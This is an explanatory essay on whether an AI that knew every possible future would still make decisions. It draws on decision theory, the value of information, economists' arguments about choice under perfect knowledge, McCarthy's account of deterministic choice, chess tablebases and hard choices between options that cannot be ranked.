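# Could an AI That Knows Every Possible Future Make Decisions? Ideal and Bounded Choice Compared

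## What it means to know all possible futures

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its possible actions. An agent is anything that chooses and acts, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists built most of the theory for agents that are unsure what their actions will lead to, because most real choices are like that. For example, a student who picks a degree does not know what job will follow.

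Suppose an ideal AI system could represent every possible outcome of every option open to it, and the correct probability of each. One may doubt that such a system would decide anything, because it seems that it would only have to look up the answer. One may also suspect that it would choose just as people do, but with better information. The question between these views is whether the system differs from a limited agent in kind or only in degree. Both views depend on the phrase "knows every possible future", which has more than one meaning.

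### Options, states and outcomes

An option is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world may be that the agent can't control and that affects how things turn out. An outcome is the result of an option and a state together. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls options "acts" and gives the example of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The states are rain and no rain, and the walker ends up wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry with no umbrella to carry. The list of states must be complete and free of overlaps, so that exactly one of them is true, and every option must be available in every state.

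Two sets of numbers complete the description. Probabilities measure how likely the outcomes are, and utilities measure how good they are, usually by the agent's own preferences. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is an option, o is a possible outcome, P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes A, and U(o) is its utility. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all possible outcomes. Under expected utility theory, the agent should take the option with the highest total, or any one of the best if several tie.

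Expected utility depends on the distances between the utilities of the outcomes as well as their order. Suppose that rain has a probability of 0.6, and that a walker assigns a utility of 10 to being dry without an umbrella, 5 to being dry with one and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. An agent that knew every outcome and every probability would still need preferences this precise before it could use the formula to choose.

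### Two routes and a bridge

Suppose an agent has to cross a town and cares only about how long it takes, with each minute counting the same. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes if a bridge is open and 60 if it is shut. The bridge is open with probability 0.7, and the agent's choice of route does not affect whether the bridge is open.

| | Bridge open (0.7) | Bridge shut (0.3) | Average |
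|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Route B | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 minutes |

Route B takes an average of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 minutes. If each minute lowers utility by one unit, Route A has an expected utility of −30 and Route B of −32, so the agent takes Route A. If the probability of the 20-minute trip were 0.75, the two routes would be equally good, and above that Route B would be better. An agent that has every outcome right but the probability slightly wrong could therefore choose the wrong route.

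On seven days in ten, Route B would have been ten minutes faster than the route the agent took, but that does not make the choice a mistake. The engineer Ronald Howard made the same point about a company bidding for a contract in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). The company can find the best possible bid given its uncertainty and still lose the contract, or win it and lose money.

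### Three kinds of knowledge

An agent that has the whole table has *knowledge of the possibilities*, which means it knows "all outcomes and their probabilities" for each option. The table is the same whether the bridge is open or shut today, so an agent that knows only the table cannot tell which is the case. If we added columns for wind, traffic and burst tyres until no possibility was missing, the agent would know more about what might happen, but it still would not know what today's trip on Route B would be like.

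Whether an agent could know all the present facts and still assign a probability of 0.7 depends on what a probability is. Decision theorists often treat probabilities as degrees of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formula doesn't require this, and one may use objective chances instead. If a keeper has already shut the bridge, the 0.7 reflects the agent's ignorance, and a better-informed agent would replace it with 0. If the bridge depends on a truly random process that has yet to run, the 0.7 may be an objective chance, in which case the agent has no further present fact to learn.

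*Conditional foreknowledge* is knowledge of the outcome each option would have if the agent took it. On the morning of the trip, the agent knows whether Route B would take 20 minutes or 60. It takes B if the time would be 20 minutes and A if it would be 60. Its average over many mornings is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30, or 23 minutes, compared with 30 for the agent that has only the table. The difference of 7 minutes is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it chooses. All of the gain comes from the days when the bridge is open and the agent saves 10 minutes, because on the other days it takes Route A, as it would have done anyway.

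The 0.7 is still needed to work out what certainty is worth. Howard explained why by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to sell a company the answer. Until the clairvoyant speaks, the company has only its old probabilities for judging what the answer will be. The value of foreknowledge also depends on what the agent can do with it. In Howard's bidding example, the company is unsure of its own costs and of its rivals' lowest bid. Knowing the rivals' bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs, although its range of uncertainty is only twice as wide, because the company can then bid just under its rivals whenever the contract looks worth having.

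Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *The Value of Information and Control*, describe two general properties. The value of information is never negative, because at worst the agent can ignore what it has learned. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned. If Route B took 35 minutes with the bridge open, the agent would take Route A every day, and a perfect forecast of the bridge would be worth nothing. The value is also the most time the agent should spend getting the information. A 5-minute detour to look at the bridge before choosing would be worth making, because it would bring the average to 28 minutes, but an 8-minute detour would not be, because it would bring the average to 31.

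The figure of 7 minutes holds for an agent that treats every minute alike, but minutes are the wrong unit for an agent that gives more weight to avoiding a very late arrival than to gaining an early one. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists two measures that analysts use when attitudes to risk matter: the rise in expected utility from having the information, and the most the agent should pay for it.

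Conditional foreknowledge is also limited, because it requires a fact about what would have happened. In the bridge example, the bridge is already open or shut, so there is a fact about how long Route B would take even on days when nobody takes it. In another case, someone refuses a bet on a coin toss and the coin is never tossed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility uses this case to argue that there may be no outcome that would have resulted from the toss. If that is right, an agent could know every fact and still lack conditional foreknowledge of the bet.

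*Full foreknowledge* is knowledge of what will actually happen, including the agent's own choice. On a morning when the bridge is open, the agent knows that Route A would take 30 minutes and Route B 20, and it also knows that it will take Route B. A record of only what will happen that day would include the trip on Route B but not how long Route A would have taken, so the agent also needs the conditional facts to compare the routes. Knowing its own choice in advance saves no time, and the average stays at 23 minutes.

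Knowledge of the agent's own choice is also an odd input to that choice. Poole and Mackworth define the value of information about a fact only where the fact does not depend on the decision, since otherwise their model would contain a loop in which the decision and the fact depended on each other. Their definition covers information about the state of the bridge but not about which route the agent will choose, so the usual method of valuing information can't determine how much knowing that choice is worth.

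What an agent can treat as an option also depends on which of the three kinds of knowledge it has. An agent that has only the table shouldn't count "take Route B over the open bridge" as an option. That option promises 20 minutes and beats everything else, so the agent would choose it every morning, even when the bridge is shut. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to eat a berry that may be a blueberry or may be poisonous. Even though the berry is in fact a blueberry, "eat a blueberry" is the wrong description of the walker's option because it leaves out the risk. Schwarz's rule is that an option should contain no information the agent is unsure of. With conditional foreknowledge, an agent can fairly describe its option as "take Route B and arrive in 20 minutes" on mornings when the bridge is open.

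### Facts and their consequences

An agent can also fall short of complete knowledge by not working out what follows from the facts it has. For example, it may know from the table that Route B takes 20 minutes with a probability of 0.7 and 60 minutes with a probability of 0.3, but not know that the average is 32 minutes because it hasn't done the calculation.

A logically omniscient agent does not have this second shortcoming, because it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The idea comes from the standard formal models of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes. In these models, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. Anything that follows from the statements an agent knows is also true in all those worlds, so the agent knows it too, however long the proof. No person is logically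 omniscient, since someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing every theorem.

Factual omniscience, knowing every fact about the world, is different from logical omniscience, at least for facts such as whether the bridge is open. A logically omniscient traveller may not know whether it is open, because the answer can't be deduced from the table. Chess players have the opposite problem. They can see the whole position, which together with the rules determines the best moves, but they still have to search for those moves. Russell and Subramanian remark in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that a program guaranteed to find the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.2* likewise lists computational limits as a separate dimension of difficulty from an agent's uncertainty about what it senses and what its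 actions will cause.

The chess case shows that "having" all possible futures is ambiguous. The rules of chess determine every possible game, and a small program can store those rules, but it would be strange to say the program therefore knows every possible game in a way that helps it play. For the imaginary AI system to have useful knowledge of the possible futures, something must already have worked them out, and the system must still compare them.

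An ideal agent reasons without error, and its reasoning takes no time or effort. This makes it logically omniscient in effect, but it need not know all the facts. Some moral philosophers define their ideal agents as fully informed, but the theory of rational choice does not require this. A perfectly rational agent in Russell and Subramanian's sense acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility given the information it has received. Expected utility is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so "perfect rationality does not require omniscience", as they put it. An ideal agent that has received no news of the bridge therefore rightly takes Route A.

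Knowing more facts would change how such an agent plans. Poole and Mackworth's chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* starts from the observation that an agent that is not omniscient cannot just plan a fixed sequence of steps. It has to plan how it will react to what it finds. For example, it might plan to look at a bridge and then either cross or turn back. An agent with conditional foreknowledge of the whole trip could choose every turn before setting out.

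A bounded agent has limited time, memory, computation or information, as every person and computer does. Russell and Subramanian hold that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. They propose instead a standard that a real machine can meet, bounded optimality, which means running the best program the machine can run. The imaginary system with the complete table is unbounded in one respect, since its table includes every possibility. That it reasons without using time or computation, or knows what will in fact happen, would be separate assumptions.

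### Calculating, deliberating and deciding

To calculate is to derive a result from inputs by a rule, as in multiplying out the averages for the two routes. To deliberate is to weigh reasons for and against one's options to settle what to do. To decide is to settle, for reasons, which option to take. These definitions differ, but they leave open whether a single process could satisfy all three.

The expected-utility formula does not settle that question, because it does not specify how an agent arrives at its choice. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that expected utility theory is a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, not a procedure to follow. Rational agents act as if they maximised expected utility, but they need not work out any averages or even have the concept. If a driver takes Route A on a hunch and a computer selects it by calculating expected utilities,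 their choices are equally good by this standard.

Schwarz treats a decision as a state that is caused by an agent's beliefs and desires and that in turn causes the act. Whether a hiker at a fork in the path goes left or right depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires and on how these combine, whereas somebody who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they think or want. In the sense that matters for decision theory, an agent can do something if some decision available to it would bring that thing about. A decision is available if the agent would have made it with suitably different beliefs or desires.

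This sense of "can" doesn't require freedom from cause and effect. Schwarz points out that AI researchers apply decision theory to machines whose actions one can predict from their design and inputs. In this sense, the agent with the route table has two options even if everybody who has seen the table knows it will take Route A, because it would have taken Route B if its estimate for the bridge had been higher. Philosophers dispute whether going from "30 is less than 32" to setting off along Route A is a decision or only the end of a calculation.

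## Whether complete knowledge leaves anything to decide

Several economists have argued that an agent with perfect knowledge would not choose, because only one action would make sense and the agent would take it. If they are right, the traveller with the complete table for the two routes takes Route A without deciding to, and an AI system with such a table for everything it could do would not decide anything either. Choosing would then require limited knowledge, which is also one reason people choose badly.

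### The economists' argument

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), imagined an economy in which nothing changes and everybody has perfect knowledge of their situation. Goods would flow automatically from producers to consumers. A firm might still have managers to coordinate its workers, but they would do routine work like everybody else and bear no responsibility. Knight doubted that intelligence would exist in such a world and thought all organisms would likely be automata. When there is uncertainty, the main task is to decide what to do, and carrying out the work becomes secondary. Businesses then need people who make judgments that may be wrong and take responsibility for them.

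The people in this example don't need foresight. Their world never changes, so they could find the best arrangement by trial and error and then repeat it forever. They would act from perfect habit and no longer need to compare options. The example therefore doesn't settle the case of an agent that has complete knowledge and does compare its options.

Brian Loasby, another economist, put the point more generally in 1976. *Typicality and Novelty* (Augier, 2001) quotes him as writing that if knowledge is perfect and the logic of choice is "complete and compelling", then "choice disappears" and only stimulus and response remain. He called this a paradox because economists study reasoned choice, which requires some knowledge and some logic. Both of his conditions matter, since chess players have all the facts but no compelling logic until they find the best move.

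The standard economic theory of choice describes a buyer who knows their income and completely ranks everything they could buy. Chick and Dow (2012), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, object that such a buyer has only one possible "choice". They extend the objection to buyers who don't know what will happen but have the "stochastic equivalent" of perfect knowledge, with settled preferences about what to have in each possible state. In their view, real people decide somewhere between complete knowledge and complete ignorance. People know something about the past and present, and have a limited ability to imagine and judge what may follow. Chick and Dow add that believing one had perfect knowledge would be irrational, and they ask how anyone in a state of certainty could tell.

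The British economist George Shackle described decision as "choice in face of bounded uncertainty" in *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961). He argued that perfect foreknowledge would leave nothing to choose. He also argued, in a passage quoted in *The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle*, that unlimited uncertainty would make choosing between acts pointless, because no act would make any difference to what could follow.

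Shackle also thought that a person who makes a decision creates something new that nobody could have predicted, even with perfect knowledge of the world beforehand. In a 1972 book, he argued that the idea of rational choice contains a paradox. To choose in a provably best way, people must fully know their options, but they can fully know only what has already happened, which they can no longer choose. He concluded that people choose between experiences they imagine.

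If a decision must be unpredictable in this sense, then a fully informed agent can't make one, but neither can many ordinary people. Suppose someone is so honest that all their colleagues correctly predict they will refuse a bribe. Most of us would say this person decided to refuse, and would think no less of the decision for being predictable. Augier raises the further difficulty that a choice can tell us something about the chooser only if it is neither fixed in advance nor random, and that Shackle explains why choices are new much better than he explains how people know enough to make them.

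### Where the argument leads

The economists' argument can be put in three steps:

1. Complete knowledge and fixed preferences single out one option.
2. If an agent's knowledge and preferences single out one option, the agent has nothing left to choose.
3. So an agent with complete knowledge and fixed preferences doesn't choose, and only responds.

The opening claim fails if two options tie for best or the agent can't compare them. It holds in many other cases, including the choice of routes, so the argument would still be important if the rest of it worked.

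The argument also applies to the traveller who has only the route table, because it doesn't require the agent to know what will happen. Earlier in his book, Knight argued that a business doesn't need to foresee particular events if it knows every possibility and its probability. Chick and Dow's "stochastic equivalent" extends the argument in a similar way.

However, the argument also applies to agents who know much less. Suppose a second traveller wrongly thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the bridge is open. This traveller expects Route B to take 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes on average, and so takes it. The mistaken belief singles out Route B just as the correct table singles out Route A, so if the informed traveller has nothing to choose, neither does the misinformed one. The same holds for every agent with definite probabilities and utilities, except where options tie.

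Chick and Dow might welcome this result, since the standard theory is their target. Following the economist John Maynard Keynes, they hold that people usually can't put numbers on the probabilities that matter to them. But people without those numbers also end up with one option. Keynes described investors who follow the market's view because they have nothing better to go on, and such a convention can settle what an investor does as completely as a calculation would. Showing that investors choose and fully informed agents don't therefore requires some other difference between them. Shackle's answer was that a choice is a first cause, which nothing before it determines. The dispute is then about determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, rather than about how much the agent knows.

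In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a different distinction, between deciding and choosing. According to a Social Science Research Council summary of the book, he used "deciding" for a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and "choosing" for the product of judgment, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. He concluded that people should never leave important decisions to computers, because computers lack compassion and wisdom.

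In Weizenbaum's terms, the AI system with the complete table decides but doesn't choose. However, the same is true of a pocket calculator that compares two routes using bad data, and a person who knew every fact could still choose. Weizenbaum's contrast depends on how an agent reaches its answer, so it doesn't support the claim that complete knowledge removes choice. It does raise the question of where the system's preferences come from. If a person used judgment to set them, the system's decisions depend partly on that person's choices, in Weizenbaum's sense.

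### Possible options and rational options

An agent with a single best option still has a choice to make, because the best option is not the only one. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that decision theory depends on this distinction. Theorists draw a series of choices as a tree, in which each fork is a point where the agent can go on in more than one way. Even if only one path through the tree is rational according to the theory, the others remain possible.

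List makes this precise by treating each complete path through the tree as a possible world. At any fork, the worlds still open to the agent are the paths that match what it has done so far. This definition doesn't use utilities or probabilities, so labeling each branch with the exact value of its outcome would not remove any branch.

List argues that the other branches are necessary for the theory to give advice. If an agent could do only one thing, recommending it would be trivial, and recommending anything else would violate the principle that "ought" implies "can". At best, the theory would identify which of several apparent options was real, instead of finding the rational option among several possible ones.

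He finds a similar problem when economists use the theory to explain or predict behaviour. Suppose somebody takes an apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, and takes the banana when offered only the banana and the coconut. An economist can explain both choices by saying that the person likes apples best and coconuts least. If the person could never have taken any other fruit, the economist would instead have to say that only the apple is available when the person falsely believes all three fruits are. Economists normally learn people's preferences by offering them options and watching what they take. They could no longer do this, because the options would depend on people's false beliefs, which nobody can see.

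A defender of the economists' argument could reply that the traveller won't take Route B, given what it knows and wants, so Route B is not possible in any sense that matters. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in an essay on free will, similarly noted that somebody may say of an option with obviously bad results, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". The speaker uses "can" in two senses, meaning that the option is open to them but that they would never choose it over the alternatives. Chick and Dow's remark that the buyer has only one possible "choice" is true if it means that the buyer's preferences rule out the other options. But the buyer still had something to choose between, because preferences can only rule out options that the buyer has.

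The forum essay *Possibility and Could-ness* explains the word "could" using some of the first AI programs, which were simple planners. A programmer gave such a planner a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turned one state into another. In this sense, the planner could reach a state if some sequence of its actions leads there. It could reach many states that it will never bring about, and learning the value of each one wouldn't change which ones it could reach.

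List goes further and holds that the alternatives are real. Physicists believe in gravity and the Higgs boson because their best explanations need them, and he thinks the same standard supports free will. Itzhak Gilboa, a decision theorist, calls free will an illusion, although he thinks it is essential to rational decision-making. Answering the economists doesn't require settling that dispute, because if alternatives are an illusion, they are an illusion for ignorant agents too.

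List's argument applies only to things whose behaviour is best explained by goals and beliefs. He says the moon and the weather have no options, because physical laws are enough to explain what they do. A fully informed AI system would have options only if "it took Route A because A is faster on average" explained its behaviour better than a description of its circuits.

### Choosing by a fixed rule

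McCarthy, who was one of the founders of AI research, gave an account of what such a system would have to do inside. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a choice into two parts. The agent works out which actions it could take and what each would lead to, and then takes the action whose consequences it prefers. Every step can be deterministic. For two actions, the rule is:

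Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ if not

Here s is the agent's present situation, and Result(a, s) is the situation that would follow if the agent took action a. Result gives one possible future for each action but doesn't determine which will come about. Choose uses those futures to select an action, and in a second formula the agent does whatever Choose selects. A deterministic process can therefore represent a world with open possibilities and need that representation to reach its result.

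McCarthy's example is a man called greedy John, who can choose between an action that would leave him with $2 million and one that would leave him with $1 million. John prefers more money, so the formulas imply that he takes the first. McCarthy thinks this may be about as simple as a system with free will can be. Because John has conditional foreknowledge, the economists' argument implies that he has nothing to choose, but he does choose by McCarthy's definition. McCarthy adds that the account would be the same if the results were only probable, so it also covers the traveller with the route table.

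McCarthy's definition excludes agents that react to a situation without comparing what different actions would lead to. He thinks a frog catching a fly does this, and that people do it much of the time. Comparing consequences is slow, and one purpose of practice is to replace it with an automatic reaction. Knight's workers would have become automata in this way, through long repetition in a world that never changed. An agent that had complete knowledge and still compared its options would differ from them, even if it always did the same things.

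He also suggested an experiment to tell comparison from reaction. An ape pulls a lever left or right, which sends a prize bouncing through six baffles to either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set the baffles in 64 ways. The ape could memorise the right response to each setting. But if it practised on 32 settings and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting where the prize would go.

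Gary Drescher, another AI researcher, reached a similar view. McCarthy reports that Drescher's 1991 book *Made-Up Minds* contrasts rules that go straight from a situation to an action with a design that predicts results and assigns them values. McCarthy also says that the "choice system" in Drescher's later book *Good and Real* (2006) corresponds closely to his own account. Both hold that a machine can choose even if its choice is determined, as long as it is determined by a comparison of the machine's options.

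One can object that McCarthy has only redefined free will. He allows for this by saying that readers may call it "imitation free will" if their philosophy requires it. He also leaves out consciousness, praise and blame, which many people consider part of free will. But he identifies a real difference between comparing options and merely reacting, and complete knowledge doesn't remove it. People who insist that a choice can't be determined must deny that greedy John chooses, but they must also deny that most agents who know less than he does make choices.

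Another possibility is that choosing takes time. Blum and Blum (2022) consider a robot in a deterministic world, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which fixed rules determine each step from the one before. Their account of how the robot can have free will depends on computation taking time. If they are right, an ideal agent that reasons instantly might not choose, since it would never be undecided. This would be a better reason for calling it an automaton than its complete knowledge. But if a traveller chooses when comparing 30 with 32 takes a second, and still chooses when it takes a millionth of a second, it is hard to see why they wouldn't choose when it takes no time. McCarthy's definition requires a comparison but sets no minimum time for it.

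*Decisions are not about changing the world*, an online forum post, takes the more radical view that to decide is to find out which possible world one lives in. It compares people to passengers in a car who watch the landscape go by and believe that they are driving. For example, twins who reason in exactly the same way must each cooperate or defect. They get $1 million each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. Since they can't act differently from each other, only two worlds are possible, and each twin learns which one is real by "deciding".

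On this view, an agent could know every possible world and still have something to decide, because it might not know which one is actual. It would have nothing left to find out only if it already knew what it was going to do.

One commenter objected that people, cats and driverless cars decide things all the time in the ordinary sense of the word, and that real cars have real steering wheels. After a crash, investigators want to know what the driverless car detected and what it decided. Someone replied that the more we know about an agent, the less it seems like one. This may partly explain why a fully informed machine seems like an automaton, but it concerns an observer's knowledge of the machine, not the machine's knowledge of its options.

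The comparison with a passenger also leaves out that which world the twins live in depends on how they weigh $1 million against $1,000, whereas a passenger's wishes don't affect where the car goes. If the twins wanted less money, they would both defect. A twin can therefore find out which world is real by comparing the two amounts, because that comparison makes that world real.

### A complete table for chess endings

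Chess endings are a real example of complete knowledge in a small domain. An endgame tablebase is a database of every legal position with certain pieces on the board. For each position, it gives the result if both sides play perfectly and the number of moves needed to reach that result.

A computer builds the table by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black, and marks as lost every position in which the player to move is in checkmate. It then marks as a win in one move every position from which the player to move can reach one of these. It also marks as lost every position in which all legal moves lead to a win for the opponent. The computer repeats these steps until it finds no more wins or losses, and the positions that remain are draws. Since a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, programmers build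 the smaller tables first.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson wrote programs that used tables like these to play endings with up to five pieces, including the kings. Programmers had finished the six-piece tables by 2005 and have since finished the seven-piece ones. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions, and a compressed version takes about 18 terabytes. The longest forced win in them takes 549 moves. Chess begins with 32 pieces, so even these tables cover only a small part of the game.

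A tablebase can't select a move until somebody has decided what counts as the best result. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some positions that are wins in principle are draws in a tournament. A player who wants the fastest checkmate may need a different move from one who wants to win before the opponent can claim a draw.

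The tablebase also evaluates each position as if the opponent will play perfectly. It shows that a position is a draw, but not which drawing move is most likely to confuse a tired opponent. To choose that move, a player would need to know how probable each reply is, which the tablebase doesn't provide even though it gives complete knowledge of the game's possibilities.

Suppose a program with a tablebase, an ordinary chess engine and a person all face the same ending and play the same move. The engine searches ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move with the best prospects. The person thinks about two or three moves and imagines what might follow. If we judge only the move, all three did equally well.

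McCarthy would distinguish between a system that compares its options and one that looks up the answer. He says chess programs choose, in his sense, because they compare the consequences of different moves. He contrasts them with a possible noughts and crosses program that looks up its move for each position in a table. It would play exactly like a program that considers its options, but it would not be choosing. He puts Thompson's endgame programs in the same class, because they use a table instead of looking ahead, and concludes that whether a system chooses depends on its structure as well as its behaviour.

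McCarthy's noughts and crosses example uses a table of moves, but the tablebase described here is a table of results. A program that uses it has to list its legal moves, look up the position each leads to, and choose the move with the best result. It therefore compares the consequences of its actions, even though it looks only one move ahead. McCarthy says that the simplest form of free will involves no more branching than that, so the program meets his definition and resembles greedy John more than the frog. A program whose table gave only the right move for each position would not meet the definition.

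The other two players also mix looking up moves with working them out. Engines store the scores of positions they have examined, so that they don't have to search them again after reaching them by another route. An experienced player may win a simple ending entirely from memory. By McCarthy's standard, this expert isn't choosing each move, although a beginner who struggles to find the same moves is. It would be odd to conclude that the expert has less control over the game, since the expert, unlike a table of moves, could stop and compare the moves if something unexpected happened.

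### Whether the table or its builders decide

If a program only looks up its moves, the people who built the table may have made the real decisions. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that converses by typing. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on its list that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block held that the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'.

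Block's conclusion is about intelligence, but it extends naturally to decisions. His programmers judged every reply in advance, so they decided what the machine would say. The builders of a chess tablebase did much less. They wrote a program containing the rules of the game and a method for working backwards, and nobody looked at most of the 424 trillion positions. The computer compared the possible moves in each position as it built the table. If the table stores only moves, the comparing was done before the game began, most of it by a machine. Whether one says that the builders decided on a move depends on whether setting up a method that finds the move counts as deciding on it.

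*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for acting, if its actions affected the world differently. This test doesn't depend on how the system works inside. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that stalemate, which is now a draw, became a win for the player who left the opponent with no legal move. A person who heard about the new rule would start to aim for such positions. An engine would too once a programmer had added the rule to its search, although it might still misjudge some positions because its scoring was designed for the old game.

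A table of moves would stay the same, so a program using it would keep avoiding positions that now win. A table of results would also be out of date, and a program using it would compare moves by the wrong values. The builders would get a new table if they ran their method again under the new rule. By this definition, neither table is an agent on its own, but the larger system that includes the builders and their method may be one.

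The imaginary AI system with complete knowledge could have either kind of table. If its table lists the outcomes of all its options and it compares them, it would know when an option's outcome changed, because its knowledge is complete, and could choose differently. If its table lists only the right response to each situation, it would behave like the first system until the effects of its actions changed, and then it would go wrong. But this second system doesn't know every possible future, even if its builders did, because its table contains no outcomes.

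## Choices that complete knowledge does not settle

An agent can know every outcome and its probability and still face a tie, a pair of options it can't rank, or an endless series of options with no best one. These cases are exceptions to the economists' starting claim that complete knowledge and fixed preferences single out one option. The claim also takes the agent's preferences for granted, although a list of outcomes doesn't determine how good any of them is. In some of these situations the agent need only pick an option at random, while in others it still seems to have something to decide.

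### Ties

Buridan's ass, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, is a hungry donkey halfway between two identical bundles of hay. It has no reason to go to one rather than the other, so it stays where it is and starves. The donkey can see that both bundles are the same, so its problem isn't a lack of information.

People get past such cases easily. A shopper who wants soup takes one of the identical cans on the shelf. In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" and reserved "choosing" for taking an option because one prefers it. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* (2012) argues that picking is possible and perfectly reasonable. The donkey has no reason to eat the left bundle rather than the right one, but it has an excellent reason to eat one of them, because starving is worse than eating either.

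A machine needs only a rule for breaking ties. McCarthy's formula for greedy John contains one, since it selects the second action in a tie. A coin toss would also work, although someone would first have to decide which option gets heads, and that decision is also a tie. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from lotteries, hunches and acting on a brute desire, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification.

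Tied options can differ. The two routes tie if the bridge is open with probability 0.75, although only Route A ever takes exactly 30 minutes. The traveller can toss a coin, just as a chess player can when a tablebase lists several equally good moves. But a small change can break the tie. If Route A took 29 minutes instead of 30, the traveller should take it. Until something like that changes, further deliberation would only waste time.

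### Options that are hard to rank

Many choices look like ties but don't behave like them. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, describes a diner who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier than the other. To find out whether they are equally tasty, the diner adds whipped cream to the pie. The pie now tastes better than before, but the diner may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. If the desserts had been equal, the cream would have tipped the balance, as one minute did for the routes. Philosophers know this as the small-improvement argument:

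1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. The pie with cream is a counterexample, so they are not equally good.
5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equally good.

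More information wouldn't help the diner, who has tasted everything and is the authority on their own taste. The same may be true of more serious choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that the choice would be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. He would still have to decide how much his contribution to the war mattered compared with his mother's well-being.

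Wang also gives a real example from medicine, in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. Sending livers farther gives patients in different regions more equal access, but it also increases transport time and the risk of damage. For each policy, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance the organs travelled. They could rule out a policy if another was better in at least one respect and no worse in the others. Of any two remaining policies, each was better than the other in at least one respect, and the researchers left the choice to policymakers.

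Expected utility theory doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that an agent either prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. If each option had a single utility number, one would be higher or the two would be equal. Wang suggests instead using several sets of weights, each an acceptable way to balance the agent's aims, and counting a choice as hard when different sets favour different options. Suppose someone choosing a holiday gives Lisbon 8 for low prices and 4 for architecture, and gives Barcelona 4 and 8. If prices get 60% of the weight, Lisbon wins by 6.4 to 5.6. If they get 40%, Barcelona wins by the same margin. Raising Lisbon's score for prices to 9 would break a tie, but it doesn't settle this choice, because Barcelona still wins by 6.4 to 6.0 under the second set of weights.

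### Ignorance, vagueness and commitment

Some philosophers think that in a hard choice, one option really is better or the two are equal, and people just don't know which. If so, an agent that knew how good and how probable each outcome was would have nothing left to settle. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) also argue that if two things can both have some quality, one of them has at least as much of it as the other. They argue that many obviously valid inferences depend on this. Chang answers the appeal to ignorance by arguing that people have authority over their own tastes, and that in other cases they can be sure enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and the two aren't equal, much as they can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights.

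Vagueness is another possible explanation. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument in its title fails to distinguish options that can't be compared from options for which it is indeterminate which is better. Broome uses colours to explain the idea in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple definitely isn't, but some colours between the red and the purple are borderline. In the same way, leaving is definitely better for Sartre's student if he can easily reach Britain, and staying is definitely better if he will almost certainly fail. Broome argues that vagueness fully explains the cases in between.

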